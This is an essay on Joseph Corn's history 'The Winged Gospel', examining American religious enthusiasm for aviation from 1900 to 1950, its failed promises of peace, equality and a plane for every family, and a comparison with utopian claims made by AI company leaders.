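# Joseph Corn's "The Winged Gospel" and the comparison between the promises of flight and the promises of AI

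## What Corn found: flight as a religious cause in America

In the first half of the twentieth century, a belief took hold in the United States that flight would transform human life for the better. Americans coined the phrase "the winged gospel" for this belief in the 1920s, and the Stanford historian Joseph J. Corn later used it as the title of his book *The Winged Gospel: America's Romance with Aviation, 1900–1950*, which Oxford University Press published in 1983 and Johns Hopkins University Press reissued in 2002. Corn argued that enthusiasm for the airplane had come close to being a religion, with evangelists and a holy day.

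Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) salvationism bring up Corn's history of aviation because they hear in today's promises about AI the same faith that he found among the airplane's supporters. AI salvationism is the expectation, often expressed in religious terms, that advanced AI will deliver humanity from disease, poverty, war or death.

Corn treated the winged gospel as a case of technological utopianism, the belief that a machine or technique will by itself produce a far better society. In an interview with Eve Gerber, *The best books on Aviation History*, he named railroads as an earlier case and personal computers as a later one. The architectural historian Adnan Morshed, in *How early aviation inspired American utopianism*, traces a similar utopianism from the Wright brothers to Mark Zuckerberg.

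Corn also told Gerber that he did not invent the phrase. It appears often in the aviation press and newspapers of the 1920s and 1930s, especially after Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris in 1927. The believers themselves used this religious language, which supports Corn's thesis better than a comparison supplied by a sceptical historian would. People of the time also had a milder word, airmindedness, for enthusiasm about aviation and the future they expected it to bring.

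The book draws on magazines, newspapers, sermons, verse and other popular culture. In a review for the journal *Isis*, excerpted on AbeBooks, Alex Roland praised its thorough research in primary documents. These sources are good evidence of what enthusiasts said and what editors thought would interest their readers, but weaker evidence of how many readers agreed.

### How a machine became a cause

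The opening sentence of "The Winged Gospel", as reproduced by Open Library, describes tens of thousands of people converging on Fort Myer, Virginia, in the late summer of 1908. The Wrights had first flown almost five years earlier, but they had avoided publicity since, and most Americans either had not heard about it or did not believe it. Now Orville Wright was flying in public for the Army. One spectator who had come as a sceptic could only repeat "My God! My God!"

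At an air meet in Los Angeles in 1910, a visitor described the wait for takeoff as "the moment of miracle", a phrase Corn took up. The same year, a Chicago pastor remarked that he had never seen such wonder on the faces of a crowd. Christopher Gehrz, a historian at Bethel University and a biographer of Lindbergh, quotes both in *The Winged Gospel*, his review of the book for Patheos' Anxious Bench blog. He also quotes Corn's inference from such scenes that people watching an airplane leave the ground could describe it only in words borrowed from the supernatural.

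In *The Winged Gospel*, a short U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission essay that restates his argument, Corn describes men and women who called themselves disciples, evangelists and missionaries of a "holy cause". Some held high office. Corn counts Senator Hiram Bingham of Connecticut among the influential evangelists. In 1931, after flying back to the Capitol from a round of golf, Bingham posed on the wing of an autogiro (a forerunner of the helicopter) and claimed that the machine was almost as safe as a church pew. Such people made three main promises: airplanes would bring lasting peace, they would promote equality and democracy, and every family would own one.

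Corn's first explanation for why the airplane stirred more religious feeling than the locomotive is that it flew in the sky. He pointed out to Gerber that people have for millennia placed their gods overhead, as the Greeks did on Mount Olympus. When human beings began to move about there, it seemed to some that humanity had changed. The view from the cockpit added to this feeling, because at a thousand feet the trash and broken-down cars disappear and everything looks gorgeous, as if flight had already improved the world. Some people took the link between the sky and heaven literally. When Lindbergh was a young pilot selling short rides in Mississippi, an elderly Black woman asked him, in complete seriousness, what he would charge to fly her to heaven and leave her there.

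Corn's second answer is particular to the United States. In the nineteenth century, evangelical revivalism, a movement of mass preaching and conversion, spread through the country while it was industrialising. Revival preachers told their hearers that with enough faith they could reproduce heavenly perfection on earth. In a passage that Gehrz quotes, Corn argues that this optimistic religion, joined to an industrial revolution, encouraged people to see secular improvements as religious progress. They came to see machinery as a "gospel worker". Adults heard sermons that mixed up flying with spiritual ascent, and children learned verses about rising above the skies to be with Christ. Americans were therefore ready to see a real flying machine in religious terms when one appeared.

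Almost any culture that puts its gods in the sky might greet flight with awe, so the sky's religious associations cannot explain why Americans in particular built a cause on flight. The revivalist inheritance has to explain that.

### Rites and missionary work

Airminded Americans tried to make flight part of their lives. Couples married in airplanes often enough for the songwriter Alma Ives to publish "Wed in an Aeroplane" in 1919, and at least one couple began their honeymoon by parachuting from the plane.

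In 1929 a woman in labor in Miami hurried to a nearby airfield and boarded a plane with a pilot, two nurses and her husband, who was a doctor. About twenty minutes into the flight, while still over Miami, she gave birth to a girl called Aerogene, whom a newspaper counted among "the rising generation". Corn gives this account in his essay for the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission; in the later interview he said the husband flew the plane and an obstetrician delivered the baby at 5,000 feet. Also in 1929, some men in St. Louis took a cow up to 2,000 feet, milked it, and dropped the milk over the city in small containers on parachutes.

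There is reason to doubt how much faith was behind all this. Corn places the aerial stunts in the decade of flagpole sitting and goldfish swallowing, and he explains that enthusiasts did ordinary things in the air to make the public airminded. That sounds more like advertising than worship, though missionary work might involve both.

The ceremonies at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, where the Wrights first flew on December 17, 1903, look more like religion. In *The Bishop's Boys*, a follow-up post on Patheos, Gehrz quotes Corn's description of the brothers' first machine as a relic, "not simply a piece of the true cross but the cross itself". Believers kept the anniversary much as Christians keep Christmas. For the twenty-fifth, in 1928, Orville Wright, the pilot Amelia Earhart and a party of politicians made an official "pilgrimage" to the site, which one speaker called a national shrine. A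 sixty-foot granite monument went up there four years later.

Reaching young people took more sustained effort. In the 1920s and 1930s, schools, hospitals, department stores and radio stations promoted building model airplanes. The newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst created the largest model airplane club, the Junior Birdmen of America, whose members read advice columns in his papers and competed for prizes at flying meets. Their motto was "Today pilots of models, Tomorrow model pilots." Adults expected these children to grow up and bring about the real air age. By the late 1930s, small gasoline engines had made the models more realistic, and the meets took on a nationalistic and even militaristic tone as war approached.

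Teachers meanwhile built a movement called air-age education, with a center at Columbia University's Teachers College. They brought airplanes into the ordinary curriculum, partly to hold pupils' interest and partly because they thought pupils would need the knowledge. Publishers brought out textbooks such as *Human Geography for the Air Age*, and schools taught air-age English and mathematics too. Corn conceded to Gerber that the geography made some sense. After the Second World War, a few high schools also offered classes in "flight experience". Pupils went up in small planes to watch the pilot, feel how the wind affected the aircraft and see their communities from above, but they did not learn to fly. Their teachers believed the flights would prepare the "winged superchildren of tomorrow" for citizenship.

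The school movement is better evidence for Corn's argument than the weddings, which may have been stunts. Teachers rewrote lessons and publishers printed books because they assumed a flying society was coming. But the flight classes were few and did not last.

### Alfred Lawson and the Alti-man

Most of the believers Corn describes expected flight to improve society, but a few expected it to improve the human species. His extreme case is Alfred W. Lawson, who was born in London and had played professional baseball and written a Christian utopian novel, *Born Again*. In 1907, by his own later account, God called him to spread the gospel of aviation. He founded two aeronautical magazines and learned to fly. By 1913, according to American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage*, he was commuting by flying boat from his home on the New Jersey shore to his office in New York.

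In 1916 Lawson published "Natural Prophecies", an article about a distant future in which aviation had changed the course of human evolution and produced a superhuman, "Alti-man", who lived permanently in the sky. Gehrz quotes Corn's comment that Alti-man "was nothing if not a god". Corn adds that the figure epitomised the gospel's greatest hope, that mortals on mechanical wings might become angelic and divine.

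That is a lot to conclude from Lawson alone, especially since he later founded his own belief system and a short-lived university to teach it. But he also worked in the aviation industry. In 1919 he built an eighteen-passenger airliner and took it on a tour of American cities that covered about two thousand miles. His wild beliefs about what airplanes would finally do to mankind did not stop him from holding a sober view of what they would soon do and acting on it.

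### How historians received the book

Before Corn, enthusiasts wrote most aviation history. They focused on machines and pioneers and tended to leave out whatever reflected badly on either. Dominick Pisano, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, wrote in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight* that Corn had turned the subject "on its ear" and that "nothing was ever the same" afterwards. Pisano thought Corn's thesis could also explain the older histories, since if aviation had been something like a faith, its historians would be likely to treat its heroes as saints.

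The change was slower than Pisano's phrase suggests. He also cites James Hansen of Auburn University, who concluded in 1989, six years after Corn's book, that the field was still mainly the work of enthusiasts and had fallen behind other kinds of history. Pisano (2014) made a more moderate claim in *New Directions for the History of Aviation*, crediting Corn with having "initiated the cultural discussion" of how Americans represented aviation and with being the first to voice doubts about its inherent goodness. He was reviewing three new books, on American airlines and American power, stewardesses, and male flight attendants. Their subjects suggest how far the field had by then moved from engines and record attempts.

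Later general works have also drawn on Corn's account. *The Ecstasy and the Agony of Our Romance With Flight*, a 2003 essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute for the centennial of the Wrights' flight, told the story of the winged gospel much as Corn had and listed his book among the "excellent works" it used as sources. Gehrz later used the idea in his biography *Charles Lindbergh*, which Publishers Weekly described as a study of a man whom an admiring public had made into an idol.

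### All Americans, and only Americans?

Gehrz liked the book but thought Corn struggled not to overreach. Gehrz wrote that Corn often seemed to attribute enthusiasm for flight to "Americans" in general while offering only a few, perhaps exceptional, examples.

It is fair to complain that the evidence doesn't show how many Americans shared the faith in flight. Corn wrote that it energised the fliers and also "millions of other Americans", while the Foreign Policy Research Institute put the converts in the thousands at first and then in the hundreds of thousands. Estimates that far apart suggest that nobody has counted. A baby born over Miami and a prophecy of sky-dwelling supermen show that some people took the faith to extremes, but not how many others held a milder form of it. Crowds are weak evidence of belief, since people may have gone to Fort Myer to witness a miracle or just to see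 whether the plane would fly.

Some narrower claims are better supported. Those about private planes, for instance, can draw on wartime polls. Gehrz accepted that Americans trying to explain what aviation meant had drawn on a religion in which angels flew and God lived in the heavens. That claim is about language, which Corn's sources record best.

Corn's other sweeping claim was that the gospel was uniquely American. He wrote that the English were more realistic and did not imagine that the airplane would create a utopia. Most of them were anxious about the coming of flight, and London newspapers were already discussing invasion from the air in 1908, the year before Louis Blériot flew across the Channel.

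Brett Holman, a historian who works on British fears of air attack, discussed this passage in Airminded's *Winged gospels*, which History News Network also carried in December 2006. He found it "undoubtedly correct" as a broad generalization. He had come across very few British texts that even hinted at a gospel of flight, and the most striking of them supports Corn because it links that gospel to America. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), a chapter called "An Americanized planet" describes a future world state whose citizens make a ritual of flying. A priestess drops each newborn by parachute, and the father catches the child on the wings of his plane.

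Holman has reservations about contrasting American optimism with British pessimism. He would not call the British realistic, because they often greatly exaggerated what bombers could do. He also finds that people in both countries hoped aircraft would end war. Gertrude Bacon, one of the first British women to go up in an airplane, wrote in 1909 that the machine had brought universal peace a step nearer by adding a new horror to warfare. Holman reads this as consistent with British pessimism, since the peace would come through terror. But he concedes that Major George Squier of the U.S. Army was making basically the same argument in 1908, and that at this point it may stop being useful to sort the two countries into optimists and pessimists. He also mentions that his research leans toward the violent side of flying, so he may have missed some British enthusiasm.

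Continental Europe is a harder case for Corn, because the hopes that the historian Robert Wohl (1993) collected there in *Republic of the Air* were as exalted as the American ones. The Italian writer Gabriele D'Annunzio said in 1910 that aviation would create a new civilization in which frontiers and property rights would lose their meaning. F. T. Marinetti, the founder of Futurism, an artistic movement that glorified machines and speed, declared that "wings sleep in the flesh of man". In Russia, the Futurist Vasily Kamensky gave up literature to become a pilot and returned to it after he crashed into a Polish bog in 1912.

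French journalists who watched Wilbur Wright fly near Le Mans in 1908 compared him to a monk and credited him with an almost religious faith, as Gehrz noted in his second Patheos post, drawing on Wohl's book *A Passion for Wings*. A course text from Le Mans University describes European talk about early aviation as often bordering on religious worship.

Marinetti's winged men closely resemble Lawson's Alti-man, and Marinetti did not get them from American revival preachers. If Italians and Russians could arrive at similar ideas without that revivalist tradition, then the old association between the sky and the divine probably explains more of flight's religious appeal than Corn allowed, and revivalism explains less.

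European and American hopes for flight still differed in who was to benefit. D'Annunzio imagined an elect of pilots who would look down on the earthbound with a scornful smile. Kamensky's fliers spat on the people below. Benito Mussolini, who took charge of Italy's air ministry himself, told a gathering of aviators in 1923 that flying would remain the privilege of an aristocracy and that everyone else should envy it. None of these men promised every family a plane. Wohl's witnesses are mostly poets, novelists and politicians, so they are no better a guide to ordinary Italians than Corn's anecdotes are to ordinary Americans. But on the evidence from both sides, a safer version of Corn's claim would be that religious hopes for the airplane arose in much of the West, and that Americans gave them a democratic and rather practical form by tying salvation to a plane that a family might one day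 own.

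## What flight was supposed to bring, and what it brought

The promises of peace, equality and a plane for every family each combined a technical promise with a social one. A technical promise is about what a machine will be able to do, such as fly from New York to Paris. A social promise is about how society will change as a result, for example that countries a few hours apart will stop fighting each other. Believers in the winged gospel tended to move from the first to the second with little argument for why one would lead to the other.

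### Two arguments that flight would end war

Enthusiasts had two reasons for expecting airplanes to bring peace, which do not fit together very well. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, they thought aviation would make all nations partners through cultural contact and trade, or it would make war so horrible that no sane person would wage it.

The argument from contact was that airplanes, which cross borders as easily as rivers, would bring the world's peoples together and their rivalries would fade. In his essay for the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Corn cites the editor of *Flying* magazine, who still held this view in 1915, when aircraft were already killing civilians in Europe. The editor called the First World War "the last great war in history" and expected that in less than a decade airplanes would remove the national rivalries behind such wars.

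Wendell Willkie, the Republican who lost the 1940 presidential election to Franklin Roosevelt, gave the idea its largest audience. In 1942 he toured the wartime Allies by air with Roosevelt's support. He traveled 31,000 miles in a Liberator bomber, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's catalogue entry for its copy of *One World* (1943), his book about the trip. In a radio address after his return, *Our Reservoir of World Respect and Hope* (1942), Willkie told listeners that he had left Chengtu in China on October 9 and reached the United States on October 13. He said there were "no distant points in the world any longer." He included the line in *One World*, which had a print run of more than two million copies, according to World Politics Review.

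Corn told Gerber that the book showed a gospel-like belief in the airplane as a peacemaker, and that this belief was ironic during a war that killed 60 million people, many of them because of the airplane. That may be a little hard on Willkie. In a passage in The Globalist's *One World*, he says there will be no peace unless countries begin to break down unnecessary trade barriers. Governments would have to do that regardless of how fast people could fly.

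Because airplanes could fly over borders, states extended those borders into the sky, which went against the argument from contact. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, still the main legal charter of international civil aviation, gives each state absolute authority over the airspace above its territory, according to an occasional paper from the Indian Society of International Law (ISIL, 2025).

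Major Squier made the argument from fear in 1908. In a statement that Airminded quotes from Corn's book, he reasoned that the men who provoked wars had always been fairly sure of their own safety, and would think twice if aircraft put them "in the thick of it". He returned to the theme in *Scientific American* in January 1909. Taint (2022), in *Major General George Owen Squier*, quotes the end of that article, where Squier expects military aircraft to make war less likely. It also quotes his warning that every major power was developing them feverishly and that a country which waited for war to break out would be too late. Both points suited an officer who wanted the Army to buy aircraft. The warning proved more accurate than the hope. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, it had no up-to-date aircraft fit to fight in Europe, and Squier, by then Chief Signal Officer,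 had to oversee a $640 million program to build some.

The Wright brothers had a different argument for why flight would prevent war, one that relied on neither friendship nor terror. In a letter of June 1917, which appears in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*, Orville wrote that he and Wilbur had thought their invention would make further wars "practically impossible", and that the French Peace Society had given them medals for it. They reasoned that airplanes would keep surprise attacks from succeeding, and that no country would attack an equal if it knew it could win only by wearing the other side out. By 1917 the technical half of this prediction had come true, since Orville wrote that each side knew exactly what the other was doing and neither could win. But they had gone to war anyway, and he now expected the airplane to make the fighting last for years.

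By the 1930s, people who argued that fear of aircraft would prevent war could point to a much more frightening machine. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) describes the British theory of the "knock-out blow", in which bombers would attack a nation's cities to break its morale. The nation might collapse within days or weeks, with civilian casualties in the millions. Stanley Baldwin, the former prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1932 that the bomber would always get through. Dread of bombing did not prevent the next war, even though politicians in London and Berlin knew that bombers could reach them. Bombers burned Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo, and in August 1945 single aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

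A defender of Squier could reply that he was right but too early. Many people credit nuclear weapons with keeping the great powers from fighting each other directly since 1945, and bombers carried the first of those weapons. Nobody can test this claim by rerunning the Cold War without them. Even if it is true, deterrence between a few nuclear-armed states is much less than an end to war.

Gehrz credits H. G. Wells and Harold Wyatt, both English, with predicting before 1914 that air war would spread far beyond the battlefield. *The Wings of War* (1909), in the New Zealand daily Wairarapa Age, relayed an article from a British review describing how aircraft might hover like hawks over the sea and destroy merchant shipping. Pessimists made mistakes too. Theorists of the knock-out blow expected a short war, but the Second World War lasted almost six years.

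### An air force for the League of Nations

Between the wars, some internationalists, mostly British, tried to turn the hope of peace through aviation into a workable plan. In *Technological Internationalism*, Zaidi (2021) describes proposals from around the time of the 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva, under which states would give up their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations and keep only light aircraft. The League would run its own airline and air force. In the introduction to his book *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Zaidi explains that the airline would bind the world together through trade and communication, while the air force would enforce the peace.

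Perhaps the most influential plan for an international air force came in 1934 from Philip Noel Baker, an academic specialist in international relations. According to Holman, Noel Baker wanted a thousand aircraft for Europe at no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries were spending on their national air forces. The force would have fighters but no bombers, because bombing cities would only make the quarrel more bitter. Its bases would be in smaller countries such as Sweden, so that no powerful government could seize them. Its chief of staff would also come from a small country, because the great powers would not trust one another's officers. In its 1935 manifesto, Labour promised to propose an international air police force. Winston Churchill became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, the society that campaigned hardest for such a force.

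J. M. Spaight, a jurist at the Air Ministry, argued that Europe would have to federate before it could have an international air force, because no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace. Lord Davies, who had founded the New Commonwealth, answered that the League's members had already given up the right to go to war except under certain conditions, and would be giving up nothing more. Later events supported Spaight's view. By 1937 it was clear that neither Germany nor Italy would join, and L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore, was asking for some 3,000 aircraft so that the force would be a third stronger than the largest national one. He imagined it bombing Italy's ports and dams. Such a force would have joined the arms race that its supporters hoped to stop.

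National interest also shaped the plans for a shared airline. In the chapter on wartime civil aviation in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), Zaidi finds that British internationalists wanted a powerful international body partly to hold back American airlines, while most American internationalists agreed with their own industry in wanting as little regulation as possible. The plan for an international air force survived in Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, but Zaidi notes that nobody ever formed the force.

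These planners thought the airplane would bring peace only with a treaty, a staff and a budget behind it, so they were not quite believers in Corn's sense. They could not find governments willing to sign such a treaty.

### Equality in the air

Women and Black Americans who hoped that flight would make them equal had different ideas about how. The pilot Margery Brown, in a 1930 article called "Flying is Changing Women", argued that women who flew became more confident and independent, and would be less willing to accept unequal treatment from men on the ground. Another pilot, Louise Thaden, predicted that distinctions of sex in the air would become impossible once flying was common. Corn told Gerber that some people thought whites would drop their racial hostility if they saw Black aviators fly. A few Black pilots also expected aviation to give the race "opportunity" and a "great future",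 Corn writes in his U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission essay, although the law still permitted discrimination on the ground.

Women and Black Americans did fly. During the Second World War, the Women Airforce Service Pilots delivered new planes from factories to bases, which freed men from much of the flying inside the United States. The Army trained Black pilots at Tuskegee, Alabama, but in a segregated program, extending to flying the segregation that existed on the ground. *The Divided Skies*, Robert Jakeman's history of how that program began, is on the reading list that Pisano compiled for the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

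Corn concludes that airplanes had not ended discrimination by 1950. Brown may still have been right about the women she knew, since her claim was about what flying does to a pilot, and very few women became pilots. Thaden's prediction likewise depended on flying becoming common, so it failed along with the promise of a plane for every family.

People also hoped flight would bring economic equality. Railroads stood for corporate power because whoever owned the track could set the terms, but nobody could own the air. "Even Rockefeller with all his power" had not managed to control it, an aeronautical publisher wrote in 1908. That was true, but the Wrights held patents, which the courts upheld against their rival Glenn Curtiss, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In 1929 the Curtiss and Wright companies merged. Pan American Airways made most of its money on routes that no other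 airline served, and Corn told Gerber that it charged as much as customers would pay. The State Department also favored the airline.

### A plane for every family

The prediction that families would own airplanes is easier to check than the prediction that flight would bring peace, because airplanes can be counted. Within one lifetime Americans had gone from horses to electric streetcars, bicycles and the Model T, so a flying car looked like the next step. According to the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity, Orville Wright thought people would soon take Sunday-afternoon spins by airplane.

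The federal government tried to hurry this along. In November 1933 Eugene Vidal, the new head of aviation at the Commerce Department, announced that it would spend half a million dollars to produce a "poor man's airplane" with two or three seats and an all-metal body. It would cost $700, about as much as a medium-priced car. Vidal had asked some 34,000 pilots, student pilots and mechanics about such a plane and found them favorable, but manufacturers were not, and called it the "all-mental" airplane. As Corn relates in American Heritage, they already found it hard to build a simple fabric-covered plane for under $1,000, and the alloy for Vidal's plane alone would cost $360, leaving $340 for the engine, labor and everything else.

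Lawyers at the Public Works Administration, which was to have paid for the project, objected that there was nothing public about a private plane. Vidal then ordered five prototypes from different builders, using his power to buy aircraft for his own staff. Some were easy to fly, but none led to a cheap plane. The government orders did not create the demand that Vidal had hoped would bring down the price.

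The war revived the idea. In one poll 43.5 per cent of professional and business people expected to own a plane. In 1945 a study by the *Saturday Evening Post* put the postwar fleet at three to fifteen million personal planes, while the Civil Aeronautics Administration, the federal aviation agency, predicted 400,000 to two million by the end of the first decade of peace. Sales in 1946 seemed to support these predictions. Americans bought 33,254 personal planes, five times more than in any earlier year, and Macy's in New York sold them on the same floor as household appliances. But sales fell by half in 1947 and by half again in 1948, which implies roughly 16,600 and then 8,300. Sales never came close to the 1946 figure again.

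When Corn wrote his article, the personal fleet was still under 100,000 planes. He must have been writing in about 1981, because he puts the commuter flights of 1913 "almost seventy years ago", though the magazine's website now dates the piece January 2025. The table compares the forecasts with that fleet, which gives them some 35 years to come true. Its last column shows the average yearly sales each forecast would have needed over ten years, ignoring planes already in use and planes that wore out.

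| Forecast of 1945 | Planes expected | Multiple of the fleet around 1981 | Sales needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Administration, low | 400,000 | more than 4 | 40,000 |
| Civil Aeronautics Administration, high | 2 million | more than 20 | 200,000 |
| *Saturday Evening Post*, low | 3 million | more than 30 | 300,000 |
| *Saturday Evening Post*, high | 15 million | more than 150 | 1.5 million |

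For even the most cautious forecast to come true, sales every year had to be a fifth higher than in the best year on record. To reach the *Post*'s lower figure, they had to be nine times those of 1946 every year for a decade.

The airplane itself caused the collapse, because it cost too much and took skill to fly. A weak economy does not explain it, since, as Corn points out, Macy's other goods kept selling vigorously. Engineers who tried to remove the need for skill ran into another problem. For example, the government engineer Fred Weick designed the Ercoupe, a two-seater, without rudder pedals, so the pilot only had to turn a wheel, as in a car, and the plane banked by itself. Beginners loved it. But if a gust lifted one wing during a landing, the pilot could not level the plane without also turning it, which could be fatal close to the ground.

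A family plane also had to compete with the family car, which could go from door to door. Several inventors tried to build one machine that could both fly and drive. In 1936 a test pilot landed an autogiro in a Washington park, folded back its rotor and drove it to the Commerce Department. It cruised on the road at 25 miles an hour, when a Ford sedan could easily do 50. Clutches, brakes and lights made such machines heavy in the air, and their light bodies and small wheels made them slow and fragile on the ground.

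Private flying did catch on in places where these drawbacks mattered less. In Alaska and Montana, where distances are great and few people live there, many people used planes much as the prophets had imagined. The 32 families of Casa de Aero, an Illinois community with its own airstrip, did too. Most of the breadwinners there were airline pilots, who already had the money and the skill.

Better forecasting was possible at the time. In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn and two colleagues published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which attracted little notice. Pisano, writing for the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, calls Ogburn a voice of "reason and restraint" in a period of misguided optimism, and says his predictions were insightful because he went by what ordinary people thought and felt and ignored the industry's promoters. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary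 people were telling pollsters that they meant to learn to fly, and people often don't buy what they hope to buy. The manufacturers who priced the metal in Vidal's plane forecast better in 1933, though they had their own sales to protect.

### What did arrive

The inventors sometimes underestimated what aircraft would be able to do. In a 1909 remark to an Illinois newspaper, reprinted by Smithsonian Education, Wilbur Wright said that the airship would never be a load-carrier and that none would ever fly from New York to Paris, because no known motor could run for four days without stopping. Lindbergh made that flight eighteen years later. Orville was more accurate in 1917, when he wrote that passenger service would begin once the large cities had built landing fields. According to HistoryNet, only Detroit and Dayton then had even rudimentary ones.

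Mass air travel came through airlines. Corn told Gerber that none of them made much profit until the late 1930s, when the Douglas DC-3 became the first plane that could make money from passengers without a postal subsidy. After the war, entrepreneurs bought surplus military aircraft and ran cheap charters, and then jets made flights cheaper and faster. Corn's own first flight, to Brazil in 1960, took 28 hours by propeller plane; a Pan American jet would have taken about nine. By the end of the 1960s, people of nearly every class in the United States could afford to fly, though as passengers on shared planes rather than as pilots.

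Flight did make the world smaller, too. Corn cites shuttle diplomacy and rock concerts for famine relief, but also the tourism that has spoiled some fragile places. Air power became central to how the United States fights.

Some technical promises failed, as well as social ones. The family plane failed largely for a technical reason: nobody could make one that was cheap, safe and easy to fly all at once. Flight did change society a great deal, though believers were wrong to assume they knew in which direction. They had good reason to expect fast travel over any border, but whether that led to trade, tourism or bombing depended on governments, armies and prices.

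Internationalists made a similar leap after 1945 when, as Zaidi shows, they transferred their plans for controlling aviation to atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, had been one of them. He and others had believed that because the bomb was such a breakthrough in the control of matter, they could change human affairs just as radically. In lectures at Princeton in 1963, he called this belief a myth.

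## The case that AI promises repeat the pattern, and who cites Corn

Corn compared the airplane with railroads and personal computers, which shows that he did not think it was a special case. He told Gerber he saw "some validity" in the belief that machines make the world better. But he said the utopian hopes were "mostly dashed", and that the people who held them never acknowledged the downsides or the groups that a new technology would hurt.

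Critics of AI salvationism can argue from that pattern. If people promised that one machine after another would bring peace and equality, and mostly got something else, then the same promises about AI deserve little trust until someone explains why AI is different.

The pattern extends beyond these three machines. The communications scholar Vincent Mosco (2002), in *From Here to Banality*, collected prophecies about the telegraph, electricity, the telephone, radio, television, cable television and the internet. One magazine expected telegraphy to set up "the kingdom of peace". Guglielmo Marconi called radio the only force that offered any hope of permanent world peace, and David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America called television "a torch of hope in a troubled world" in 1939. Both men had a stake in the business, but the Episcopal bishop of Washington, who had none, also expected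 radio to help make the twentieth century "the age of the brotherhood of man".

*The New Republic* at first praised radio for doing away with political middlemen. But in 1927, the year of Lindbergh's flight, it complained that radio "turns to propaganda as easily as the aeroplane turns to bombing". Disappointed supporters of radio were thus citing the airplane as an example of a promising technology put to harmful use while the winged gospel was near its height.

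Mosco blames the repeated pattern on a kind of amnesia, since the prophets of each new machine hardly ever mention the prophecies about the last one. He doesn't conclude that the machines were unimportant, and points out that electricity had its greatest effect after people stopped marvelling at it. His method has a weakness, though, because someone who looks for prophecies will find them but learn nothing about machines that arrived without any.

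### Peace, access and a changed human being

AI's nearest equivalents to the winged gospel are essays by men who run or invest in AI companies. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023 and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. In autumn 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published "The Intelligence Age", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace".

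In world politics, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which liberal democracy has won for good. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a close reading of the Altman and Amodei essays, Barkett (2026) objects that Amodei spends several pages on how fragile democracy is and then describes its victory as permanent. This is an extraordinary promise, like the "last great war" that the editor of *Flying* announced in 1915. But the editor thought airplanes would remove national rivalries more or less by themselves, while Amodei writes of a fight that democracies have to win.

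The computer scientist Edward Fredkin came closer to the old promise. He taught courses on "saving the world" at MIT and Stanford and hoped for a "global algorithm" that would lead to peace and harmony, according to *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, an essay on the blog The Frailest Thing.

On equality, Altman wrote that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now", and that AI should go to as many people as possible. Distributing AI widely is a technical and commercial promise, rather like Vidal's $700 airplane, and anyone can check it by counting users. The promise of better lives for everyone is a social one. In an essay of about a thousand words, Altman had little room to explain how wide distribution would lead to those better lives.

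Amodei was more specific, and thought AI-driven growth could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person within a decade. Barkett objects that both essays present people in poor countries as beneficiaries, although they had no part in deciding what AI should be for. That objection would be fair even if the forecast came true.

The third comparison is with Lawson's Alti-man. Amodei predicted that AI would help cure most cancers and most mental illness and double the human lifespan. Others have gone much further. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Mosco quotes, expects people to "instantiate ourselves into our computational technology" and so escape death. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a civilization that spreads outward from the sun and might turn the universe into "an extended thinking entity". Moravec's vision is at least as strange as Lawson's. Amodei's is less strange,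 because people who live to 150 would still be human, and he deliberately left uploaded minds out of his essay.

More recent statements have the same tone. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, quotes several in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*. Altman expects "wonders" to become routine and then "table stakes", the minimum needed to take part. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicts that AI systems "will soon be smarter than the sum of humans." Van Geuns observes that in such accounts intelligence passes from society as a whole to systems that companies own and rent out by subscription.

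The critics' best argument is that the people making promises about AI have more influence over policy than those who made promises about flight. Nobody made policy on the basis of Alti-man, and Vidal could not get his poor man's airplane past the government's lawyers. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviews Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, which describes an "ideology of technological salvation" in Silicon Valley. Farrell writes that OpenAI's founders believed in a coming Singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve itself and human life changes beyond recognition. He adds that prominent figures in the Biden administration expected something similar soon, and denied China the most advanced chips mainly for this reason. His account of the administration relies partly on off-the-record conversations, but Jake Sullivan spoke publicly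 of AI's "potentially god-like powers" shortly before he stepped down as national security adviser.

### The prophet's disclaimer

Amodei expected criticism of this kind. Near the start of "Machines of Loving Grace" he gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits. They could do more good by working on the risks, they did not want to sound like propagandists, and he disliked both grandiosity and the "baggage" of science fiction. He wrote that he was often "turned off" by AI leaders who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation".

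Barkett replies that Amodei then does what he has just disowned, and calls this a "self-exemption move". Barkett argues that criticising prophets makes Amodei seem reasonable, which makes his own prophecies more persuasive. Barkett also considers whether this is just ordinary hedging, but says real hedging would narrow the claims that follow. In Barkett's view Amodei's opening doesn't narrow them, since he goes on to forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years and says he is open to the idea of a thousand.

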